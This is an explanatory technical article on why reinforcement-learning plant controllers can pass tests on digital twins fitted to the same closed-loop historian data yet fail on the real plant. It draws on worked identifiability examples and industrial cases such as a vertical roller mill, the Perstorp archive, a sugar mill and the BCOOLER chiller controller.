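# Testing a learned plant controller on a digital twin fitted to the same data

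## How controllers and their test simulators come from the same plant records

Refineries and cement mills record their operation minute by minute, and many have years of these records. Engineers use them to train controllers, software that chooses valve positions or feed rates based on patterns learned from data instead of hand-written rules. They also use them to fit simulators, called digital twins, where they test a new controller before connecting it to the plant. When engineers use the same records for both, a gap in the records can make the controller and the simulator wrong about the same situation, so the controller passes the test but then runs the plant badly. How likely this is depends on what the records contain and how far the new controller departs from the way people ran the plant before.

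### Records, feedback loops and twins

A plant keeps its records in a database called a historian. The historian connects to the distributed control system, the network of computers that runs the equipment, and logs operating data automatically (Kubosawa, Onishi and Tsuruoka, *Soft Sensors and Process Control using AI and Dynamic Simulation*, 2022). The exported data is a plain table. GE Vernova's *Overview on extracting data from a plant historian* recommends putting a time stamp in the first column, giving each signal its own named column, and sampling often enough to capture how every signal moves.

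Many of those signals belong to feedback loops. In a tank whose outlet valve holds the level steady, for example, the operator enters the wanted level (the setpoint), a meter measures the actual level, and the loop keeps adjusting the valve to shrink the difference, or error. The standard controller, PID, works from the size of the error, its build-up over time and its rate of change. It needs hardly any model of the tank beyond the direction the level moves when the valve opens or closes. Model predictive control (MPC), by contrast, needs a prediction model, which engineers build from historian data. It uses the model to calculate the moves that will bring the plant to its target over the next several steps.

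Loops like these keep running while the historian records, so most plant records are closed-loop data. The valve moved because the level had moved, which makes it hard to tell causes from reactions. For example, Quintanilla, Fernández and colleagues (2025) built a twin of an ore-grinding mill that an expert control system was running, in *Digital twin with automatic disturbance detection for an expert-controlled SAG mill*.

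A twin takes the plant's present state and a proposed series of control moves, and forecasts what will follow. *Data-Driven Open-Loop Simulation for Digital-Twin Operator Decision Support in Wastewater Treatment* (2026) gives the everyday example of an operator who has two aeration plans for the next shift and wants to know how ammonium, nitrate, nitrous oxide and dissolved oxygen will change under each over the next 12 to 36 hours. Ignoring noise, the real plant follows an unknown rule $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$, where $s_t$ is the state at time $t$ and $a_t$ is the control move. The twin replaces $f$ with an approximation $\hat{f}$.

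Engineers can learn $\hat{f}$ mainly from plant records, as in a fitted twin, or derive it from physical and chemical laws, as in a first-principles model. Many simulators combine the two. Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) relied mostly on physical laws in *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*. Their simulator of a factory's compressed-air system calculates tank pressure from the ideal gas equation and a mass balance, but they fitted the power curves of the variable-speed compressors to measurements. Calibrating a simulator on plant data does not always make it match the plant. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) reports that several calibrated parameters ended up at the edge of their permitted ranges, and describes this as a sign of remaining model mismatch or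 measurement error.

### Learning by trial and error, or from the records alone

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries out control moves, receives a numerical reward after each, and adjusts its policy, the rule $\pi$ that picks a move for each state. The aim is to make the expected total reward as large as possible:

$$J(\pi, f) = \mathbb{E}\sum_{t} \gamma^t\, r(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $r$ is the reward, which might penalise energy use and pressure above a limit, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

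An untrained agent makes bad moves, often many thousands of them, so engineers let it practise on a simulator. Gooch (2022) adds in *Industrial Plant Controller*, a patent held by the equipment maker Andritz, that simulators run faster than real time and can simulate equipment failures that would disable a real plant. Gooch also describes "certification tests" that a controller must pass before running the plant. Certification here means accepting a controller for use based on test results, and need not involve a legal certificate.

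In offline reinforcement learning, the agent learns from stored examples instead of practising. Each example consists of a state, the move that someone or something made, the reward and the next state. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) favours this approach for chemical plants, where a half-trained agent cannot be allowed to control production. The main difficulty is distributional shift, which *HOFLON* (2025), a paper on process start-up, describes as the agent's trouble estimating the value of combinations of state and move that the historical data do not contain. A simulator can return an answer for any move the agent tries, but a fitted simulator's answer may be no more reliable than the agent's own guess.

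### Three arrangements for training and testing

Fitted twins enter the approval of a controller in three main ways.

- Arrangement A: the agent trains in a fitted twin, and engineers test it in the same twin.
- Arrangement B: the agent learns directly from the records, and engineers test it in a twin fitted to those records.
- Arrangement C: the agent trains in one fitted twin, and engineers test it in another, of different construction but fitted to the same records.

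In arrangement A, training searches for the policy with the highest $J(\pi, \hat{f})$. The test then calculates $J(\pi, \hat{f})$ again, or counts limit violations in runs of the same $\hat{f}$. Neither step measures $J(\pi, f)$, the policy's performance on the real plant. A good score shows that the training worked, but any error in $\hat{f}$ affects the training and the test in the same way.

Arrangement B makes the test more independent of the controller, because the agent was never trained on the model used to test it. The controller and the test still depend on the same plant records, however. This is also true if engineers skip the twin and use off-policy evaluation, which estimates how a new controller would perform from data recorded under another one. The *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) recommends that method as a check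 before deployment because plants already own the data. Under arrangement C, two models built differently may extrapolate differently, and a disagreement between them would at least alert the engineers.

Some projects fall in between. *DeepThermal* (2021), a system for controlling combustion in coal-fired power units, trains its agent on plant records and on extra data from a simulator learned from operating data. The developers write that they "do not fully trust the simulated data", so they filter out doubtful samples and reduce the agent's reward when it strays outside the recorded distribution. These measures show that they recognized the problem as it affects training.

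### Published examples

The software vendor AI-OPS teaches arrangement A as a beginner's exercise about a single tank. The tank isn't real, so in AI-OPS's *Step 1* the user generates "historical" data for it, with one file for training and one for validation. The user builds the twin and trains the agent with the same training file. In *Step 2* the user fits the twin, a small neural network that forecasts the tank level from the last three samples. Over the six validation runs shown there, the mean error ranges from 5.7% to 24.1%, and the largest error is 47%. A "bump test" then moves the simulated valve in steps to confirm that the simulated level responds. The agent learns on this twin in *Step 3*, and the user "bench tests" it on the same twin in *Step 4*. The resulting graph compares what the tank did with what the twin forecasts it would have done under the agent. AI-OPS requires validation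 data that the model has never seen, but on a real site this data would come from other time intervals in the same historian and reflect the same operating habits.

Mirzaei, Kang and Yang (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Combined with Digital Twin Model for Chemical Process Control*, followed a similar order for a column that separates hydrocarbons with four carbon atoms (C4) from those with five (C5). They trained and validated an agent on a "virtual process", a neural network, and then moved it to the "real process". That real process is itself a simulation in Aspen Dynamics, a commercial package, so the twin was fitted to another simulator rather than to plant records. This gave the researchers an advantage over most plant projects, because they could run the agent freely on the system that the twin copies. Compared with MPC, the agent's two versions cut the accumulated deviation from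 specification by 67% and 80% for C4, and by a reported 100% for C5. This is fair evidence that a controller trained on a fitted twin can work on the system the twin was fitted to. It is weaker evidence about conditions absent from the network's training data, which the study did not set out to test.

The 2024 congress paper *A Data-Driven Approach for Optimizing Dry Classification Grinding Circuit Efficiency* uses records from real cement-grinding equipment. Kirchner logged operating data every minute and fitted two models to them, one for the particle size of the product and one for the flow of reject material. He used 80% of the data for fitting and 20% for testing. The models followed the measurements well over short periods, with small discrepancies in particle size over longer ones. He then trained five reinforcement-learning algorithms in the twin. For a further evaluation, he abruptly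 changed the target size from 35 to 25 micrometres in a simulated environment based on "virtual replicas of industrial-scale plants". The best algorithm settled on new setpoints within ten minutes. If the replicas were new models of the same data, this was arrangement C; if they reused the fitted models, it was arrangement A with a harder task. Kirchner also notes that the amount of material recirculating through the mill rose, as expected from theory and experience, which is an informal check from outside the twin.

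In *Real-Time Optimization of Vertical Roller Mills Using XGBoost Prediction and Q-Learning Control*, Wan, Gao and colleagues (2026) used 32 days of second-by-second records from a 5,400-kilowatt mill in Hangzhou. They fitted one model to the motor current and another to the vibration, using the first 25 days, and found average errors of 1.3% and 5.8% on the last seven. They trained the control agent entirely on these models. They then applied it to 48-hour stretches of past operation and reported that peak current fell from 181.9 to 170.0 amperes and peak vibration from 5.51 to 4.99 millimetres per second. These improved figures must be predictions, because the agent could not control the mill during hours that had already passed. The system later ran in the control room for two weeks without failure, and for that period the paper gives response times and operators' impressions. The researchers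 warn that any systematic bias in the fitted models passes into the agent's policy.

Arrangement C would often take little extra work. In *LSTM-Reinforcement Learning Hybrid Approach for P80 Forecasting and Control in Grinding Circuits*, Gomez Paredes and Gomez Sucasaca compared four neural networks fitted to historical grinding data and trained their agent in one of them. Another network, with 17 inputs instead of nine, had almost the same forecasting error, about 3.5 micrometres, and could have served as a second twin. Testing the agent on it would probably have added little, since two networks that agree so closely on the records may have learned the same thing from them.

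### What is in dispute

A fitted twin does catch plenty of faults. If a programmer has reversed the sign of a valve signal or mixed up two units, the simulated plant will usually go wrong within minutes. The same holds for poor tuning, such as a controller that overreacts and sets the level swinging, provided that the swings stay within coverage, meaning the combinations of plant condition and control move that the records contain in useful numbers. There the twin has data to go on, and engineers can measure its accuracy. The dispute concerns errors outside coverage, and the argument against relying on the twin there has five steps:

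1. Plant records cover only part of what the plant can do. (Tested in *What routine plant records leave undetermined*.)
2. Outside that part, the records do not constrain a fitted twin, and its forecasts depend on the kind of model that the engineers chose. (Tested in *Why a twin can fit the records and still mispredict new control moves*.)
3. A new controller may take the plant there. (Tested in *How training steers a controller towards the twin's errors*.)
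4. The controller's errors there are related to the twin's. (Tested in the same section as step 3.)
5. So a pass there proves little about the real plant. (Weighed in *How much a pass on the twin should count*.)

At the Hangzhou mill, Wan and colleagues divided each of four control settings into ten bands, giving 10,000 combinations, of which normal production visited fewer than 1,200. The recorded motor current never exceeded 181.9 amperes, just below the 182 at which thermal protection trips, so the fitted model had no examples above the trip point. Early in training, the agent picks nine moves in ten at random, and the fixed limits on each setting still leave many untried combinations open to it. For those combinations, the fitted models supply both the reward and one of the safety checks, which blocks a move when the forecast current or vibration is too high. If the vibration forecast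 were too low for an untried combination, the agent could learn to favour it, the check would let it through, and it would pass a test on the same models. That would be a false-safe approval, in which a plan passes on the twin but would breach a limit at the real plant. Nothing in the paper suggests that this happened. Wan and colleagues also added a confidence gate against doubtful forecasts, though they say it does not fully remove the risk once conditions drift away from the recorded ones.

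Step 4 depends most on the arrangement. With a single twin for training and testing, it holds almost by construction. With an agent trained on the records, or with a second twin, whether it holds is an empirical question. Gaps common to both models' data can produce matching errors, but the models can also err in different directions, in which case the test may expose the fault. A shared blind spot is a situation outside the data's coverage where the errors match and the test therefore passes.

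The proposed remedies address different steps. Deliberately disturbing the plant extends the records to more operating conditions (step 1), and building the twin on physical laws constrains it where the records have no data (step 2). Independent test data weaken the link between the controller's errors and the twin's (step 4). A butadiene column at the Japanese refiner ENEOS provides one case of such data.

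## What routine plant records leave undetermined

Engineers design continuous plants to run at a steady state. A distillation column working as intended can hold the same temperatures and flows for weeks, so its data historian records readings that barely change. *Data Quality Over Quantity* (Siang, Elnawawi and colleagues, 2022) repeats an old description of such archives as "data-rich but information-poor". The millions of rows added by another year of the same operation may provide almost no new information about how the plant responds to a change.

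Operators have little reason to move a setpoint that gives good product. Alarms and trips keep the plant away from its limits, as at the Hangzhou mill, where the recorded motor current stayed just below the trip point. Data cleaning narrows the records further, because engineers commonly discard readings outside the normal operating range before they fit a model. Siang and colleagues warn that a crude filter for removing shutdowns also deletes upsets that could have been useful. MacGregor concludes in *Data-based Latent Variable Methods for Process Analysis, Monitoring and Control* that models built from routine data are valid only in the restricted region that the training data span.

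Feedback causes a loss of information that is harder to see, because it can occur even under conditions in which the plant has run for years. In closed-loop data the valve and the level move together, and sometimes no calculation can separate their effects on the next reading. MacGregor and Cinar state the general rule in *Monitoring, Fault Diagnosis, Fault-Tolerant Control and Optimization*. If a manipulated variable, such as a valve position or a heater setting, never varied independently of the others, neither the data nor any model built from them contains causal information about its individual effect.

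### One loop worked through

A single tank is enough to show the problem. Let $y$ be the liquid level above or below its setpoint, in centimetres, and $u$ the opening of the inlet valve above or below its usual position, in percentage points. Each minute the level follows

$$y(k+1) = a\,y(k) + b\,u(k) + e(k)$$

where $k$ counts the minutes, $e$ is random noise, $a = 0.9$ and $b = 0.5$. If nobody touches the valve, nine tenths of a deviation is still there a minute later. Each extra point of valve opening raises the next reading by half a centimetre. The existing controller closes the valve by 0.8 points for every centimetre that the level is too high, so $u(k) = -0.8\,y(k)$, and 0.8 is called its gain. Putting this rule into the first equation gives

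$$y(k+1) = (a - 0.8\,b)\,y(k) + e(k) = 0.5\,y(k) + e(k)$$

An engineer with only the records can measure the 0.5 very accurately, but this gives one equation, $a - 0.8b = 0.5$, for two unknowns. Every pair of values that satisfies it predicts the records equally well. In system identification, the fitting of dynamic models to measurements, $a$ and $b$ are said to be not identifiable here, meaning that even unlimited data of this kind would not determine them uniquely.

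In least squares, the usual fitting method, the trouble appears as a matrix without an inverse. To solve for $a$ and $b$, the engineer has to invert

$$\sum_k \begin{bmatrix} y(k)^2 & y(k)\,u(k) \\ y(k)\,u(k) & u(k)^2 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & -0.8 \\ -0.8 & 0.64 \end{bmatrix} \sum_k y(k)^2$$

The matrix on the right has determinant $0.64 - 0.8^2 = 0$. Ten more years of data would make the sum larger, but the determinant would still be zero.

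Fitting software may still return an answer, such as $a = 0.58$ and $b = 0.1$, which gives the twin's valve a fifth of its true strength. Some routines break the tie by choosing the pair with the lowest $a^2 + b^2$. Here that pair is $a \approx 0.305$ and $b \approx -0.244$, so opening the inlet valve on the twin lowers the level.

Neither error shows in the records. Suppose the level is 10 centimetres too high, so the old controller closes the valve by 8 points. Apart from noise, the next reading on the plant will be 9 − 4 = 5 centimetres too high. The weak-valve twin forecasts 5.8 − 0.8 = 5, and the reversed-valve twin forecasts 3.05 + 1.95 = 5. Validation data from the same archive would agree with the plant and both twins.

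The table shows what happens when the gain $K$ changes. The "factor", $a - bK$, multiplies a deviation each minute. Deviations die out if the factor's absolute value is below 1 and grow if it is above 1.

| | $a$ | $b$ | Factor at the old gain, 0.8 | Factor at gain 5.8 | Gain that removes a deviation in one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −2.0 | 1.8 |
| Weak-valve twin | 0.58 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 | 5.8 |
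| Reversed-valve twin | 0.305 | −0.244 | 0.5 | 1.72 | −1.25 |

A search for the best gain on the weak-valve twin ends at 5.8, which removes any deviation there in one step, so a test on the twin would show nearly perfect control. On the plant, this gain multiplies the deviation by $0.9 - 0.5 \times 5.8 = -2.0$ at each step. A level 1 centimetre too high becomes 2 centimetres too low, then 4 too high, then 8 too low, until the valve reaches the end of its travel.

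The size of the mistake depends on how far the new gain lies from the old one. For any twin that fits these records, with valve strength $b'$, the twin's factor differs from the plant's by

$$(b' - 0.5)(0.8 - K)$$

which is zero at the old gain and grows in proportion to the distance from it. A cautious change to a gain of 1 would have been harmless: the weak-valve twin forecasts a factor of 0.48 and the plant delivers 0.40. On the plant, the loop is stable for gains between −0.2 and 3.8. On the weak-valve twin the range runs from −4.2 to 15.8, so every gain from 3.8 up to 15.8 would earn a false-safe approval if the test checked only for stability.

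Checking a controller on a second twin sometimes helps. The controller with a gain of 5.8 gets a factor of 1.72 on the reversed-valve twin and fails, as it should. Swapping the twins' roles lets a bad controller pass. The best gain on the reversed-valve twin is −1.25, which opens the inlet valve when the tank is already too full. On the weak-valve twin, that controller passes with a factor of 0.705, because moving a weak valve the wrong way does little damage, but on the plant its factor is 1.525. This would be a shared blind spot under arrangement C, even though the valve's effect has opposite directions in the two twins.

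Anyone who knows the tank would stop a controller that fills it when it is full. A twin that underestimates the inlet valve's effect is harder to catch, because the effect has the right sign but the wrong size. A bump test on that twin would show the level rising when the valve opens, as expected.

### Reversed signs in a distillation column

Sign reversal also occurs in practice. Siang and colleagues retell a case that John MacGregor and two co-workers described in 1991. A distillation column separates a mixture by boiling it, and some of the condensed vapour returns to the top of the column as reflux. More reflux makes the top product purer. In the records of a column under automatic control, however, high reflux coincided with low purity. The controller and the operators had raised the reflux whenever purity fell, and their reactions dominated the data, so an analyst who ignored distillation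 theory would have concluded that reflux lowers purity.

The same thing happens when an engineer predicts the tank's level from the valve alone. Since $y = -u/0.8$ in the records, the best forecast is $y(k+1) = -0.625\,u(k)$. The coefficient is negative, although the valve's true effect is +0.5.

Such a model can still be useful as long as nobody acts on it. MacGregor and Cinar distinguish passive uses, such as monitoring, from active ones, such as control and optimization. For monitoring they want a non-causal model, because it has to capture how the variables normally move together and flag departures from that pattern. The same goes for soft sensors, which estimate a quality that the plant cannot measure continuously. *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control* (Bitmead, 2025) describes a successful product of this kind, a camera system that estimates the speed and bubble sizes of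 froth in mineral-processing cells. Its makers trained it on large amounts of data, and it works because the froth it films in service resembles the froth in that data. It also has no part in choosing the control law. Testing controllers on a twin is an active use, because engineers want to learn what will happen under moves that the old controller would not have made.

### When feedback data are informative

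Feedback does not always hide the plant's response. Bittencourt, Isaksson and colleagues (2015), in *An Algorithm for Finding Process Identification Intervals from Normal Operating Data*, set out the conditions under which closed-loop data suffice, for linear models with one input and one output. They call a data set informative if it allows any two different models of the chosen type to be told apart by their forecasts. For a loop with a constant setpoint, where only noise moves the plant, the data are informative if and only if

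$$\max(n_x - n_a,\; n_y - n_b) \ge 0$$

The four numbers, called orders, measure how much of the past each side uses:

- $n_a$ is the number of past measurements in the plant model.
- $n_b$ is the number of past control moves in the plant model.
- $n_x$ is the number of earlier errors that the controller uses in addition to the present one.
- $n_y$ is the number of its own earlier moves that the controller uses.

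The condition requires the controller to be complex enough relative to the model. In the tank, the model uses one past level and one past valve move, so $n_a = n_b = 1$. The controller reacts only to the present level, so $n_x = n_y = 0$. The condition uses the larger of two differences, but both are 0 − 1 = −1 here, so it fails.

A controller that also reacted to the previous level would pass, with $n_x = 1$. The next level would then depend on the two earlier levels through separate coefficients, and the second would determine $b$. Even an ordinary PI controller (PID without the rate-of-change term) passes for this tank, because its usual digital form uses one earlier error and its own last move, which makes both differences zero.

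Real loops are less likely to meet the condition because they need larger models. A textbook digital PID controller has $n_x = 2$ and $n_y = 1$. In their own search, Bittencourt and colleagues used models with $n_a = n_b = 10$, which give this controller a score of −8. An unknown delay makes the model larger still. If the engineer knows only that a valve's effect arrives within ten minutes, and the historian takes four samples a minute, a plain model needs up to 40 extra coefficients for past valve moves. Bittencourt and colleagues conclude that the condition will hardly ever hold for high-order models of loops under PID control.

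Meeting the condition also doesn't guarantee a good model. It ensures that the equations have a unique solution, but a little noise may change that solution completely. If the engineer's description of the noise is wrong, feedback also biases the estimate of the plant. The bias shrinks when noise moves the valve more, but most control engineers want noise to move it less. Bittencourt and colleagues report from experience that constant-setpoint data very rarely gave useful models, even first-order ones like the tank's.

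When the simple condition fails, changes in the setpoint have to supply the missing excitation, the variation that separates the effect of the control moves from everything else. The amount required is the smaller of $n_a - n_x$ and $n_b - n_y$, which is 1 for the tank, so a single step is enough. If the operator raises the setpoint by 10 centimetres, the old controller opens the valve by 8 points. The level in the plant rises 4 centimetres in the first minute, whereas the weak-valve twin forecasts a rise of 0.8 centimetres and the reversed-valve twin forecasts a fall of 1.95 centimetres. If the noise is small, one such episode in the archive would rule out both twins.

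$a$ and $b$ can also be found separately if the controller changes. If the plant had run for some weeks with a gain of 1.2, the records from those weeks would have shown a factor of 0.3, so $a - 1.2b = 0.3$. Combining this with the earlier equation, $a - 0.8b = 0.5$, gives $b = 0.5$ and $a = 0.9$.

### Three years of data from 195 loops

How often such episodes occur is an empirical question for each plant. Bittencourt and colleagues looked for them in a chemical plant's archive, using data from the Swedish company Perstorp. The archive covered 195 control loops for flow, level, pressure, temperature and density over 37 months. It held almost 1.15 billion samples, taken at four a minute.

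Their program analyzed each loop separately with a series of tests, starting with those that needed the least computation. It first looked for a step in the setpoint or, where an operator was running the valve by hand, in the valve position. The threshold was low, at 0.2% of the signal's range. If it found a step, the program checked whether the measurement also moved, and then whether the equations for a model had a numerically stable solution. The last test was whether past valve moves and past measurements together forecast the measurement better than past measurements alone. Only stretches of data that passed this test counted as possibly suitable for fitting a model.

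About 1.45% of the samples qualified. The program rejected 158,186 stretches of automatic operation when it searched for a step, because the setpoint had not moved noticeably. It found another 39,477 that were usable, but 39,141 of them came from the 58 flow loops, whose setpoints changed often. The other 137 loops had only 336, or fewer than three per loop in three years. These loops controlled levels, pressures, temperatures and densities, and a twin that could forecast only flows would be of little use for testing a controller.

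The last test rejected one stretch of data in which a disturbance from outside the loop made a temperature swing widely while the valve hardly moved. The stretch had passed the tests for movement and numerical stability. Without the last test, the program would have offered it to an engineer, even though the valve accounted for almost none of the change in temperature.

The 1.45% is specific to this plant and to the researchers' thresholds. For the reasons already given, they excluded constant-setpoint data in automatic operation before searching, so the search could not have found anything useful there. But their standard was modest, since they only needed data for simple linear models with which to tune one PID loop at a time. A twin of a whole unit has to represent how several valves act together, so the records used to fit it must contain independent movement in all of them. A stretch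 of data that reveals the effect of one valve on one flow may be useless for fitting such a twin.

### Using the informative episodes

Even so, a small share of a large archive can be plenty of data. At the Perstorp plant, 1.45% amounts to more than 16 million samples, an average of about 15 days per loop, though very unevenly spread. The search found every interval in which the plant's control group had run known identification experiments, along with many others. Models built from the selected intervals were very similar to those built from the experiments.

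Archives hold other useful episodes, such as when operators switch loops to manual control, when plants change product grades, and when start-ups take equipment through conditions that never occur in normal running. Arengas and Kroll (2020), in *Data selection for system identification (DS4SID) from logged process records*, agree that informative stretches are usually rare and that finding them by hand takes great effort. They developed an automatic method that also handles processes with several variables, and tried it on a laboratory-scale chemical plant.

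Several episodes together may be sufficient even when no single one is. *Subspace Identification with Multiple Data Records* (Holcomb and Bitmead, 2017) shows how to combine records separated by gaps and how to check whether the combination is adequate. The engineer cuts the records into short windows, which can come from different months, and writes each window's $\ell$ consecutive samples of the inputs and outputs as one column of a matrix. For a noise-free linear plant with $m$ inputs and $n$ internal states (the quantities that summarize its past), the data determine the model if the matrix has rank (the number of linearly independent columns) $m\ell + n$ and its input rows alone have rank $m\ell$. The window length $\ell$ must be greater than $n$, although for some plants with several outputs it only has to exceed a somewhat smaller number.

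For the tank, with windows of two samples, the required rank is 3. Under the old controller, each valve reading is a fixed multiple of the level reading beside it, so the rank never exceeds 2, no matter how many windows the engineer adds. Including a window recorded after a setpoint change raises it to 3. The method therefore depends on differences between episodes.

Holcomb and Bitmead tried the method on a 10-megawatt gas turbine that drives a pipeline compressor. They had two months of hourly data, which shutdowns had broken into 17 records. Only four of these were close to 200 hours long. The inputs were fuel flow and a bleed-valve command, and the outputs were a temperature and a shaft speed. They fitted one model to record 5, another to record 6 and a third to both, then compared the forecasts on record 17, which they had not used for fitting. The combined model had the lowest error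 on both outputs, beating the better single-record model by about 17% on temperature but only about 1% on speed. Adding record 15 as well produced an unstable model, which they left out of the comparison.

This result is encouraging but limited as support for using archives. Holcomb and Bitmead call it a proof of concept and attribute the improvement largely to the greater number of samples. Their comparison also tested one-sample-ahead forecasts on a record from the same turbine in ordinary service. The two wrong twins of the tank would easily pass such a check. Forecasting a record made under a different controller would have been a much harder test.

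MacGregor and Cinar instead accept the gaps and work within them. If operators have always raised two settings together, the data contain the effect of raising both, but not the separate effect of each. Latent-variable models describe the plant through a few such combinations. MacGregor and Cinar maintain that these models are causal for the combinations, though not for the individual variables.

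Yacoub and MacGregor studied an industrial injection-moulding process that drifted when the raw material or the weather changed. They fitted a model to data from periods when operators were adjusting the machine to restore quality. Four combinations of variables were enough to summarize the 26 process variables and the properties of the raw material. When quality drifted, an optimizer calculated new settings, constrained to stay close to the recorded combinations and within their recorded range. The scheme ran for many years and reduced scrap.

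This result is good evidence that routine data can support active control, but it depended on past adjustments by operators and on an optimizer that was not allowed to try new ones. In the tank, the only recorded combinations of level and valve position are those produced by the old controller's rule. A model confined to those combinations could recommend only a gain of 0.8.

### The sugar mill where a new controller made old data obsolete

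Even informative data can lose their value once the controller changes. Bitmead describes a project from the mid-1990s at the Victoria sugar mill in Queensland, where heavy rollers squeeze juice from shredded cane. The controller measured the height of cane in the feed chute and the torque on the rollers, and set the roller speed and the position of a flap under the chute. Cane varieties differ in how they slip and feed, and the existing controller, two separate PI loops, reacted too slowly when the variety changed.

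Instead of relying on routine records, the engineers added large probing signals to both inputs while the old controller was running, selected the best of the data and fitted a model. The controller they designed from it performed disappointingly. The model was accurate only for slow movements, the range in which the old controller had operated, and the new controller was supposed to act faster. A second design based on the same model also failed its trial. But the mill moved more in the faster range under this second controller, and another round of probing gave data for a better model. The third controller, designed from this better model, went into service. By then the engineers had dropped the older data sets.

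Part of the difficulty was that the mill is nonlinear and they chose to fit simple linear models, which could be accurate only over a limited range. A more flexible model might have made somewhat better use of the early data. But those data already included strong deliberate disturbances, and routine records from the same period would have contained less information about fast movements.

Kresta, Marlin and MacGregor had reached a related conclusion in a study of soft sensors for distillation control. They advised collecting the data under a feedback scheme as close as possible to the one in which the model would be used. This advice is hard to follow when testing a new controller on a twin, because the records all predate that controller. The engineers at the sugar mill got around this problem by working alternately on the controller and the model, with access to the real mill in every round.

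The same project overturned the mill engineers' years-old belief that closing the flap would reduce the torque on the rollers. One of the two old loops relied on this effect, but the models fitted during the project repeatedly estimated it at about zero. To test it directly, the engineers switched off the feedback and moved the flap in a single step. The chute filled for about eight minutes, while the torque drifted with the ordinary disturbances and showed no appreciable response to the flap.

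The old controller had corrected an overfull chute indirectly. When the chute became too full, the first loop sped up the rollers, which lowered the torque. The second loop responded to the low torque by opening the flap, which let the cane out. The correction was late but in the right direction, so the plant had run tolerably for years and the engineers had no reason to doubt their explanation.

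## Why a twin can fit the records and still mispredict new control moves

Suppose that whenever a reactor's cooling valve was at 40%, the temperature soon settled at 85 °C. A twin fitted to those records will forecast 85 °C for that setting, and the forecast will remain accurate under the old controller. It may be wrong for a new controller that sets the valve to 40% under other conditions, because the old controller chose that setting in response to something, perhaps an unusually warm feed, that also affected the temperature.

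Causal inference, the branch of statistics that deals with the effects of actions, distinguishes between observing a move and imposing one. $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$ is the probability of the next state when state $s_t$ and move $a_t$ appear together in the records. $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, \mathrm{do}(a_t))$ is its probability when someone makes the move $a_t$ in state $s_t$ regardless of what would normally have prompted it. A controller test needs the second probability. Engineers can check the twin against held-out records, which weren't used for fitting, but this tests only whether it can forecast the plant under its old control, because the records don't include what another move would have done at the same moment.

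Dadgostari and Nazemi (2026), in *Equilibrium Causal Digital Twins*, give a small example with two quantities that influence each other:

$$y = a\,x + \text{noise}, \qquad x = b\,y + \text{noise}$$

One system has $a = 0.2$ and $b = 1/3$, and the other has $a = 0.4$ and $b = 1/8$. With noise of suitable strength, both produce the same data, in which $x$ and $y$ each have variance 1 and their correlation is 0.5. A regression on the records gives 0.5 for both systems, but forcing $x$ up by one unit raises $y$ by 0.2 in the first and by 0.4 in the second.

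The wrong number would even score better in a held-out test. In the system with the weaker effect, forecasting $y$ as $0.5x$ gives a mean squared error of 0.75, while using the true effect, $0.2x$, gives 0.84. Forecasting with $0.5x$ works better because a high $x$ is partly a sign that $y$ was already high. Unlike the tank's fitting equations, which had no unique solution, this regression gives one precise estimate, with no sign that it is the wrong value for the effect.

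### The chiller models that ignored the controls

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) encountered this problem in real buildings, as described in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*. The team came from DeepMind, Google and Trane, which supplies building-management systems. Their controller, BCOOLER, ran chiller plants, which cool the water used for air conditioning. Every five minutes it chose values for 12 controls, including the chillers' temperature setpoints, the flow of condenser water, and the numbers of pumps and cooling towers in use. It had to minimize energy use while staying within dozens of limits.

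BCOOLER used ten neural networks, each of which took 50 sensor readings and a candidate set of 12 control values, and forecast the energy use and 24 quantities that had to stay within limits. The controller scored up to 100,000 candidates, discarded those forecast to break a limit, and normally picked the one with the lowest forecast energy use, after adding a penalty where the ten networks' forecasts differed. In about one decision in 20, it explored by deliberately trying a promising option whose forecast was uncertain.

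The team had no accurate simulator of the plants and started with less than a year of historical data. During that time, a fixed set of programmed rules had controlled the equipment, and many settings had never changed. The networks forecast these data well. But when the team altered the control values fed into a network, the forecast often did not change, so the network could not be used to choose between control moves. The sensor readings alone had been enough for a low error, because a setting that never changes in the data cannot improve a forecast.

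The engineers could not detect this fault from forecast error, so they wrote tests based on how they expected the plant to respond. For example, at a cooling load of about 200 tons (a ton is roughly 3.5 kilowatts), running two chillers takes more energy than running one, while at 800 tons it takes less. To test whether a model had learned this, they started from one recorded moment, changed the number of chillers from two to one, held every other input fixed, and compared the change in the forecast with the expected change. They combined the results for a few dozen such relationships into a single score, which became the main criterion for putting a new model into service.

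To better predict responses to the controls, the BCOOLER team kept only 50 of the 176 available readings and gave each group of forecasts only the readings and controls relevant to it. This sometimes increased the ordinary forecast error, which they accepted for the sake of better control responses. The networks still got some relationships wrong, including the effect of the number of condenser-water pumps on total energy use. The team then discarded the historical data and trained only on data from BCOOLER's own operation, although the historical set was about ten times as large. They hypothesize that the fixed rules had produced such strong correlations in the historical data that the networks could not separate the pumps' effect from the others.

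The live trials lasted three months each, one on a university campus and the other in a building with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. BCOOLER and the rule-based controller ran the plant on alternate days, and the team compared hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. BCOOLER used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other, and it stayed within the limits about as often as the rule-based controller. The trials were too short to show how much each correction contributed. BCOOLER retrained every day on new data from the plant, so it could recover from mistakes that a test before deployment would have had to catch.

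The engineers' tests were limited too, because they could cover only relationships that someone already knew, and the team estimated the size of many of these from the historical data. The tests did reveal that the forecasts ignored the controls, which a held-out test had missed.

These networks were part of the controller, and the project had no separate twin. The finding also applies to twins because engineers fit them in the same way. The model predicts an outcome from readings and moves, and software adjusts it until its error on the records is small. If the readings alone are enough to make the error small, nothing in that procedure makes the model use the moves. *Earth System World Model for What-If Simulations* (2026), on a simulator of land ecosystems, describes the same risk that a network may ignore the action because it can often infer the next state from past states and the weather.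 This fault leads a controller to make poor choices, but in a twin used for testing it could lead engineers to approve almost any controller, because a twin that ignores the moves forecasts ordinary operation whatever the new controller does.

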